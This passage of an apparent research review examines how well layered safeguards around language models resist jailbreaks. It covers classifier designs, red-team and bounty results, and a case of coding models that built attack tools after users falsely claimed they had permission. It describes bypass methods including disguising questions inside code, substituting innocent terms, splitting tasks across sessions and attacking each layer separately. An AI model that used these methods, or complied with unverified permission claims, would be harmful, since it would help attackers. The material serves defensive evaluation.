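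About 99% of the participants failed to finish, so the safeguards did very well on average. But when people can copy an attack, the time to the first success matters more than the average, and here it was less than a week. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can simply paste it in until the developer notices and blocks it. The demonstration had eight questions and the bounty had ten, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they illustrate how little a count of zero guarantees.

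Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the earlier bounty counted only universal jailbreaks. He thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Whether he is right depends on the attacker, since six good answers out of ten may be useless to a novice but quite valuable to a chemist who is stuck on one step.

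Anthropic has continued to pay for such discoveries. In May 2025, it moved its invite-only bounty to the classifiers around Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

### One classifier that sees the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in the two-classifier design. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a forbidden question past the input classifier by scattering its pieces through harmless-looking computer code and telling the model to put them together. To get the answer past the output classifier, the attackers had the model replace suspicious terms with innocent ones, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Like the staged attack on FAR.AI's pipeline, this method finds a way past each layer separately and then combines them.

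The disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally gets 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find little reassurance in this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

They replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which classifies the answer together with the prompt. Later versions added a first stage to save computing, and the final one uses a probe on the model's internal activations. Red-teamers attacked all four systems. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

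| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

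The exchange classifier did about twice as well as the two classifiers it replaced, so removing a layer helped in this case. Each old classifier checked only part of the conversation, and attackers exploited this. The new classifier also used a larger model to check answers, which may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic chose this simpler design over keeping the output classifier as an extra layer, so nobody knows whether the two together would have done better.

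The vulnerability counts are small. If the final system had been no better than the original pair, 198,000 queries would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions, the bounty rules and the version of Claude behind the classifiers also changed during testing. The results suggest an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

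Bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks against the original pair, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the third system in 569,000 queries. According to a footnote, however, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system with substantial effort and automated tools.

These bounty programs also leave out account bans, one of the main protections of a commercial service. Participants can trigger the safeguards thousands of times and continue, while an ordinary customer who did so would risk losing the account. A patient attacker could, however, spread the attempts over many accounts.

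### Does the probe add protection?

In the last two systems in the table, the first stage screens everything and passes only what looks suspicious to a second stage, which then decides. An attacker who gets past the first stage never meets the second, unlike in a reject-if-any-detector-fires defense, where the attacker must evade every detector. This design is meant to save computing, but in principle it makes the system easier to beat than running the better classifier on everything. Anthropic compensates by making the first stage very sensitive. In the third system, it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology, and a classifier that needs more computing examines the conversations that are.

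In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier, which scores them again. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's.

The developers measured the gain from combining detectors on about 7,000 exchanges that human red-teamers had produced earlier. They excluded red-teamers whose work had gone into the training data, and set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The best probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the stronger of the two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with that classifier's did substantially better than either alone, while averaging the two classifiers' scores gave only a modest gain. The probe's scores were also less closely correlated with that classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with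 each other.

No attacker was aiming at both in that comparison. The exchanges were a fixed collection, so the result has the same limitation as the guardrail ensembles that reported gains against static attacks. (The developers also chose the best weighting on the test data itself, but equal weights did almost as well, so this matters less.)

Later red-teaming tested the complete system, including the probe and the classifier, against people who could adapt their attacks. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, they found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This is the strongest published result for any version of the classifiers. But the same people did not attack the probe or the classifier alone, so the result does not measure what combining them added.

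The probe is the obvious part to attack, because an exchange it doesn't escalate never reaches the classifier. An adaptive search made the better of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes useless on Vicuna. Anthropic's probe may well hold up better, because it uses every layer of a far larger network, had much better training data, and produces a score that customers can't see.

Outsiders have found weaknesses in production systems by attacking the layers separately. McKenzie and colleagues did this to Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with a modified version of their staged attack. The 71% success rate they measured against their own pipeline doesn't apply to these systems, because finding a weakness in a commercial system doesn't require getting past all of its layers on most requests.

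### How many expert hours a jailbreak takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of several developers and measures how long its experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these attacks extracted was nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards.

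The time needed to find a jailbreak had risen sharply in one area, biological misuse. The Institute looked for universal jailbreaks that would get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests in this area. It took ten minutes to find one for the earlier system using a publicly known technique, and more than seven hours for the later system, which required a new technique. The Institute attributes the increase to extra layers, including better refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to developers' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

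A 40-fold increase is a real gain for the defender, and much larger than the gains in distortion from combining image defenses. Two measurements on two systems are weak evidence of a trend, although the increase has been described as one. Several things changed between the two measurements, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from stacking defenses. Seven hours is still less than a day's work for an expert, although the Institute expects a novice would take far longer.

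Protection outside biology was much weaker. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the Institute, put the time needed to get past safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The Institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). A more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitors haven't improved with it. An attacker might talk to it in a language or code that the weaker monitoring model doesn't understand, and adding more monitors of the same size would not necessarily help.

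The effort required has probably increased since then. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, testers including the UK Institute and the US government had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity protections. This figure isn't directly comparable to the seven hours, because it is a total for many testers who failed, while the seven hours was the time one successful search took. It also comes from the developer, which itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

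### The bypass behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that a safeguard bypass was the cause. The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the return of Fable 5 the next day.

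According to Anthropic, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This is ordinary programming work, and the classifiers had to distinguish it from the first step of an attack.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a margin that an attack has to get through before it reaches anything dangerous. For Fable 5 it made this margin wider than ever before. Anthropic argues that the Amazon technique got into the margin but no further, and that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the layers together still prevented dangerous use even though one of them failed. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, and most of the published detail comes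 from the company.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique, now a known attack, in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, and over the summer Anthropic loosened some of its restrictions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had reduced diversions of biology questions to a weaker model by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the new model was allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. By then, Anthropic permitted most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

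Classifiers were only part of the defense. Anthropic wanted jailbreaks to be either narrow or very hard to find, and it planned to detect and shut down the ones that succeeded. To detect them, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Nearly all the published experiments lack this kind of layer, which can work even when every filter has failed. But it is hard to maintain because customers dislike data retention. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic is letting eligible customers opt out until it has a replacement that stores the data on systems the customers control.

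### What attackers type

Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied how criminals use these models by collecting prompt logs and related files from computers running AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, reports that most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. It reports no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate jailbreaks. Some users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, or described the job as a security competition or an authorized search for bugs. Others put blanket permissions into files that the model would read at the start of each session. One group had built a platform that avoided refusals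 by describing every task in neutral verbs.

Some models objected, but often too late or only briefly. A man who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions used a model to build tools for flooding websites with traffic, saying he was testing his own home network. The model eventually treated his requests as suspicious and resisted repeatedly, but by then it had written the basic tools. In another case, a model warned a bulk mailer that his messages were close to phishing, then dropped its objections when he said, without evidence, that the addresses came from his own former users.

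A stack of safeguards does well against people like these, who don't search for weaknesses and give up easily, when their requests are obviously harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model, for instance, stopped every plain request but did little against the rewriting attack. A developer who looked only at ordinary misuse of this type would see almost every attempt fail and could conclude that the layers were very strong, even though none of those users had tested them the way a determined attacker would.

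In cybersecurity, Talos found that the safeguards gave little protection even against plain requests. A security engineer and a criminal can submit the same words, and the difference is who owns the target. An input classifier, an output classifier and the model all work from the same conversation, and none can check ownership. A false claim that gets past one is likely to get past the others, so more layers of this kind add little protection.

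Attackers can also evade safeguards by splitting up the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes attackers who divided a project into pieces so small that no single request appeared harmful. A safeguard that examines one conversation at a time can classify every piece correctly and still fail to detect that the project as a whole is harmful.

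The Talos logs are not a random sample, because they come from people careless enough to expose them. An attacker turned away at the first prompt would leave little behind, so the logs may exaggerate how often attackers succeed. Very careful attackers would probably not appear in them. Such logs also would not normally show which safeguards were active, or whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

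In the logs, when one model refused a task, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed it. No bounty tests this option. The UK Institute points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can disable its monitors and easily remove its trained refusals. The layers around a commercial model can therefore only protect against misuse that the model helps with more than the unguarded alternatives do.

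## What the evidence implies for designing and testing layered safeguards

### What delay can buy

Layered safeguards work best against ordinary errors and people who don't adapt to them. If a second filter catches some of the harmful answers the first misses, fewer reach users. A rare failure may never matter in ordinary use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adaptive attacker searches for one deliberately.

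Against that attacker, extra layers mostly add delay. In the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) points out that a layer too weak to stop an attack can still slow it down, raise the alarm and make it require more resources. How much this helps depends on what the defender does with the extra time.

Suppose each failed attempt has a 0.1% chance of leading the operator to investigate and close the attacker's account. An attacker who needs 1,000 failed attempts has a 37% chance of finishing unnoticed. If a second layer adds another 1,000, that chance falls to 14%, and a third layer would reduce it to 5%. So even when layers only add to the number of attempts needed, as they roughly did in the STACK experiments, each one reduces the attacker's chance of escaping notice by a constant factor. This assumes that the operator can link the attacker's accounts and that the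 attacker has to search for a working attack on the live service. An attacker who prepares on a substitute system and submits only 40 prompts to the live one would escape notice 96% of the time.

Delay also helps if the operator repairs flaws. Suppose attackers need four weeks to find a bypass and the operator then needs one week to discover and fix it. If this cycle repeats, a working bypass exists one week in five. Doubling the search time to eight weeks reduces that to one week in nine, and so does halving the repair time. An operator that repairs flaws slowly may therefore gain as much by speeding up repairs as by adding a layer. Each repair must also block close variants of the bypass, or the next search will be much shorter.

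None of this protects a model whose weights are public. An attacker can search for a working attack on their own copy, where the developer can't count failed attempts, close the attacker's account or repair the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "fundamental limitations" on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard and monitor open-weight models.

Delaying an attacker also helps less when he needs only one success. If he wants a single short piece of information, closing his account afterward doesn't take it back, so the operator has to catch him before he gets it. If he needs a long series of correct answers, the operator can still prevent most of the harm by stopping him halfway.

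### Strengthening one layer or adding another

A developer can improve the best layer or add a new one. OscarD argues for a single strong layer when the attacker is very capable, because such an attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. More layers also make the system harder to understand and give the attacker more interactions to exploit. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add barriers because no barrier is perfect, and don't see themselves as choosing between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD replied that limited resources force that choice.

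All the layers of an AI safeguard share one allowance of false alarms, so even a developer with unlimited money would have to choose between giving the whole allowance to the best layer and dividing it among several.

The better option depends partly on the scores that successful attacks receive. If they score just below the best layer's threshold, a slightly stricter setting will catch many of them. If they score far below it, as the best-documented STACK attack did, a stricter setting mainly refuses more harmless requests, and a different kind of layer is more promising. A developer can also let a weak detector alert the operator without refusing anything. Staff then have to review the alerts, but the detector causes no false refusals and still makes a long search riskier for the attacker.

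A layer's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds. Yang studied checks on the actions that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. The study had four language-model judges, which can form four different stacks of three. For each stack, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three judges missed and a further layer caught. Over the four stacks, a set of 174 pattern-matching rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. (The same action can count more than once.)

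Yang then extended the rules. The new version missed 11.1% of harmful actions when tested alone, down from 13.9%, but the total stayed at 86 because the judges already stopped everything new that it caught. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, still added nine catches.

The count excludes false alarms and treats an action that a layer refers to a human as a miss. If referrals count as catches, the rules' advantage over the fourth judge shrinks to 31 against 21. Yang also warns that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to evade all of them. The result is therefore good evidence for adding simple rules against an agent's ordinary mistakes, but not for relying on them against an adaptive attacker.

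### Layers that draw on different information

Yang measures overlap by the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of harmful actions. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions and 1% get past both, they count as two layers. If 5% get past both, they count as about 1.3. Any two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and using judges from different companies hardly helped. The rules and one judge together counted as 1.9 to 2.1.

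That advantage may not hold everywhere. On a set of risky code snippets from another team, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. A layer can also be too weak to add much, even if it fails independently of the others. On one of Yang's own test sets, which covered subjects the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions.

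Yang's rules and judges read the same text and differed only in method. Against an adaptive attacker, using different information should help more than using a different method, because the attacker may not control that information. A false claim in a prompt can't change a record of who owns the target computer or the history of the account making the request. A developer with two classifiers reading the conversation might therefore do better to give one of them access to such records than to add a third classifier.

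A layer can receive different information from the others without receiving less. Anthropic replaced its original output classifier with one that also reads the prompt, because attackers had exploited the original's inability to see it. But McKenzie and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt from their output classifier, reasoning that a jailbreak written into the prompt could otherwise fool both the input and output classifiers directly. Both arguments are sound, and Anthropic's red-teaming doesn't settle which design is better at equal cost.

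### Hiding how the pipeline refuses

The strongest STACK attack relied on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's API showed this directly. With GPT-5, an attacker could infer it by comparing the system's behavior across successive queries.

One recommendation is to make all refusals look alike, so that an attacker can't tell which layer produced one. When a classifier blocks a request, for example, the main model can write the refusal. Timing also has to match, because an input classifier might refuse in a tenth of a second and an output classifier only after the model has written an answer. The remedy is to run every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it.

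This means paying to generate answers that nobody will read. It also conflicts with streaming answers to users, because an attacker who sees an answer stop halfway can infer that he got past the input classifier. With a uniform refusal, honest users also can't tell what to change in their requests.

Uniform refusals don't stop an attacker who prepares on a substitute, as in the transferred STACK attack. To make transfer harder, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to keep safeguard models and any close relatives private. A developer that openly releases a similar model, or offers its classifier as a separate moderation service, gives attackers a model to practice on. Training the safeguard on private data, or building it from an unreleased base model, should also make it less like any substitute. It is unclear how different it must be, since the STACK attack transferred between two model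 families.

Designers have strong reasons not to depend on any of these secrets. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. Their counterexample is a defense that adds the same random numbers to every output of a classifier. An attacker who knows what one output should have been can subtract it from the output received and recover the numbers.

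A private safeguard model meets these conditions poorly. Replacing it takes new training, and every refusal or acceptance reveals something about its decision boundary. It is also hard to hide completely which layer blocked a request, since the response's timing or wording can reveal it. Developers should still conceal these things, because doing so can make an otherwise easy staged search difficult. But they should first test the system against an attacker who knows everything about it, and count any benefit from secrecy as extra. A defense that withstands this attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but not necessarily the other way around.

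### A test in five steps

A hypothetical chatbot has two layers of safeguards. Layer A checks the request, layer B checks the answer, and the system refuses if either flags a problem. Each layer rejects 1% of harmless requests. Before attacking, the testers write down a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because without one, no experiment could contradict the claim that the defense works. Here, the attacker knows how both layers work and wants useful answers to 200 harmful requests, with up to 1,000 attempts at each. Without the layers, the attacker gets useful answers to 180 of them.

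First, the testers attack each layer separately, using a search designed for that layer. They get 120 requests (60%) past A alone and 80 (40%) past B alone. Multiplying these rates would predict that 48 requests (24%) get past both.

Second, they attack the whole system, where a single prompt must get past A and the answer it produces must get past B and still be useful. This attack succeeds on 52 requests, close to the prediction. To check whether the search has run long enough, they double the number of attempts, as Carlini and colleagues recommend among other checks, and the total doesn't rise.

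Third, they remove layers and repeat the attack. With both classifiers gone, it should succeed on about 180 requests, but it succeeds on only 110. A limit on prompt length, which the developers had added to save money, was cutting off the long stories that the attack relied on. The testers shorten the stories, and the attack succeeds on 178 requests without the classifiers and on 68 with both. Removing A raises the 68 to 80 and removing B raises it to 120, so B provides most of the protection. Carlini and colleagues advise attacking a version without the protective parts because something that nobody intended as protection can break an attack by accident.

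According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Sabre's designers skipped adaptive attacks and didn't test their defense against adversarial examples with parts removed. They reported higher accuracy against a 100-step attack than against a one-step attack, although the longer attack should be at least as strong. Fixing one line of code was enough to break the defense.

Fourth, the testers take the prompts that beat one layer and try them on the other. Of the 120 that beat A, 36 also beat B, and of the 80 that beat B, 44 also beat A. An attacker who knew only about A would get 36 requests answered, about half as many as one who attacked both.

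High transfer rates may only mean that the layers do nothing. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's cross-test, excluding the guard model, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the layer they were made for and 69.5% against the others, because most of those layers barely affected the attack. Testers can detect this by running the same prompts on the model without any defenses.

In the invented example, the cross-test also finds six requests that the joint search had missed. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as lost if any attack succeeds on it, so the pair's total rises from 68 to 74. Any prompt that gets past both layers also gets past B alone, so the testers count the successful attacks on the pair against B as well, and B's total rises from 80 to 84. Without this correction, a combination can seem weaker than one of its own layers, as happened in the 2017 experiments on feature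 squeezing.

Finally, the testers compare the pair with its stronger layer, B, at the same false-alarm rate. A and B together reject 1.9% of harmless requests, so the testers make B stricter until it rejects 1.9% by itself, then attack it again.

| Invented system | Harmless requests rejected by the layers | Harmful requests answered, of 200 | Median attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 0% | 180 | 5 |
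| A alone | 1% | 120 | 60 |
| B alone | 1% | 84 | 130 |
| B alone, stricter | 1.9% | 78 | 150 |
| A and B | 1.9% | 74 | 400 |

At the original settings, adding A to B seemed to save ten requests. At an equal false-alarm rate it saves four, and another run of a random search could reverse that difference. The result might also change at a different false-alarm rate, so Carlini and colleagues suggest a curve covering all thresholds.

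The pair more than doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs per success. This increase could justify keeping A if the operator watches for repeated refusals and closes accounts. But if attackers can practice on a copy, the stricter version of B alone would do about as well and be simpler to maintain.

A defense can pass these steps and still fail, because the testers may have missed a better attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy their whole checklist. They favor re-evaluation by outsiders even when the designers have been careful. In 2019 they estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defenses, only one re-evaluated existing ones. McKenzie and colleagues add that a time-limited red-teaming exercise can greatly overestimate security, so human testers shouldn't replace automated attacks on the full pipeline.

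### What a safety argument can claim

A safety argument, or safety case, explains why a system is safe enough to use. Developers might base one on documents that feature layering prominently. McKenzie and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's 2025 roadmap for AGI safety all appeal to defense in depth. Those versions show how widely developers accepted the principle, but not what each company requires today.

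The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defense in depth a core principle of risk management. It also states that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that some safeguards have a much better record in real use than others. An update to its 2025 edition stated that combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens overall protection. Combining safeguards is reasonable as a general policy, but that doesn't establish how strong a particular combination is.

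A developer can claim what the tests measured. For the invented chatbot, the claim might be that testers who knew both layers, with 1,000 attempts per request, got 37% of harmful requests answered, and that the operator would probably detect such repeated attempts before one succeeded. The claim about detection needs its own evidence, such as a trial in which testers attack the live service without warning the staff. The developer can't infer the risk from the number of layers. After breaking thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that some of the underlying techniques might still improve robustness, but that anyone who claims this must support it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

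Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the chance of all safeguards failing together depends heavily on how correlated their failures are. Ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if the failures coincide perfectly. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, the overall risk is at least 1%, even if their failures are otherwise independent.

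Dung and Mai looked for such conditions among techniques that aim to make an AI system safe through its training or design, instead of filtering what it reads and writes. They considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's cost, including any loss of performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
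- Systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Several AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Systems apply what they learned in safety training in dangerous ways when circumstances change.

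The table counts the conditions to which each technique is vulnerable, according to their summary.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions, of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's ratings of its answers | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Uses an AI's ratings, guided by written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments | 6 |
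| AI debate | Has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and adjusts concepts inside the network | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person divide tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques need few resources and fit easily into current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would still be exposed to those five. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only weakness they share is dangerous generalization from safety training, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining these two, though it is still unclear whether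 debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai call their conceptual analysis exploratory. They judged each entry by reasoning about how the technique works, without running experiments. Some entries are debatable even on their own account. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they suggest in the text that it may be prone to both. The entries also don't include probabilities. An analysis like this can be used to challenge a safety argument by identifying a weakness that several layers share, but it can't establish that the layers fail independently.

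For the hardest case, showing that a superhuman AI is aligned, OscarD would prefer one strong argument whose every step people can check over several vague ones. OscarD concedes that such arguments are hard to find and may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed, which is a reason to keep some backup.

A safety argument also has to describe the system that actually runs. One of the judges Yang tested missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referring an action to a human counted as stopping it, and 9.8% if it didn't. The lower figure is valid only where someone reviews the referrals in time. In the same study, Yang sent 112 batches of requests to another judge, and the provider answered 50 of them with a different version of the model than the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was in the log entries for each call. A developer whose layers depend on outside models should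 record the version on every call and repeat the tests when it changes.
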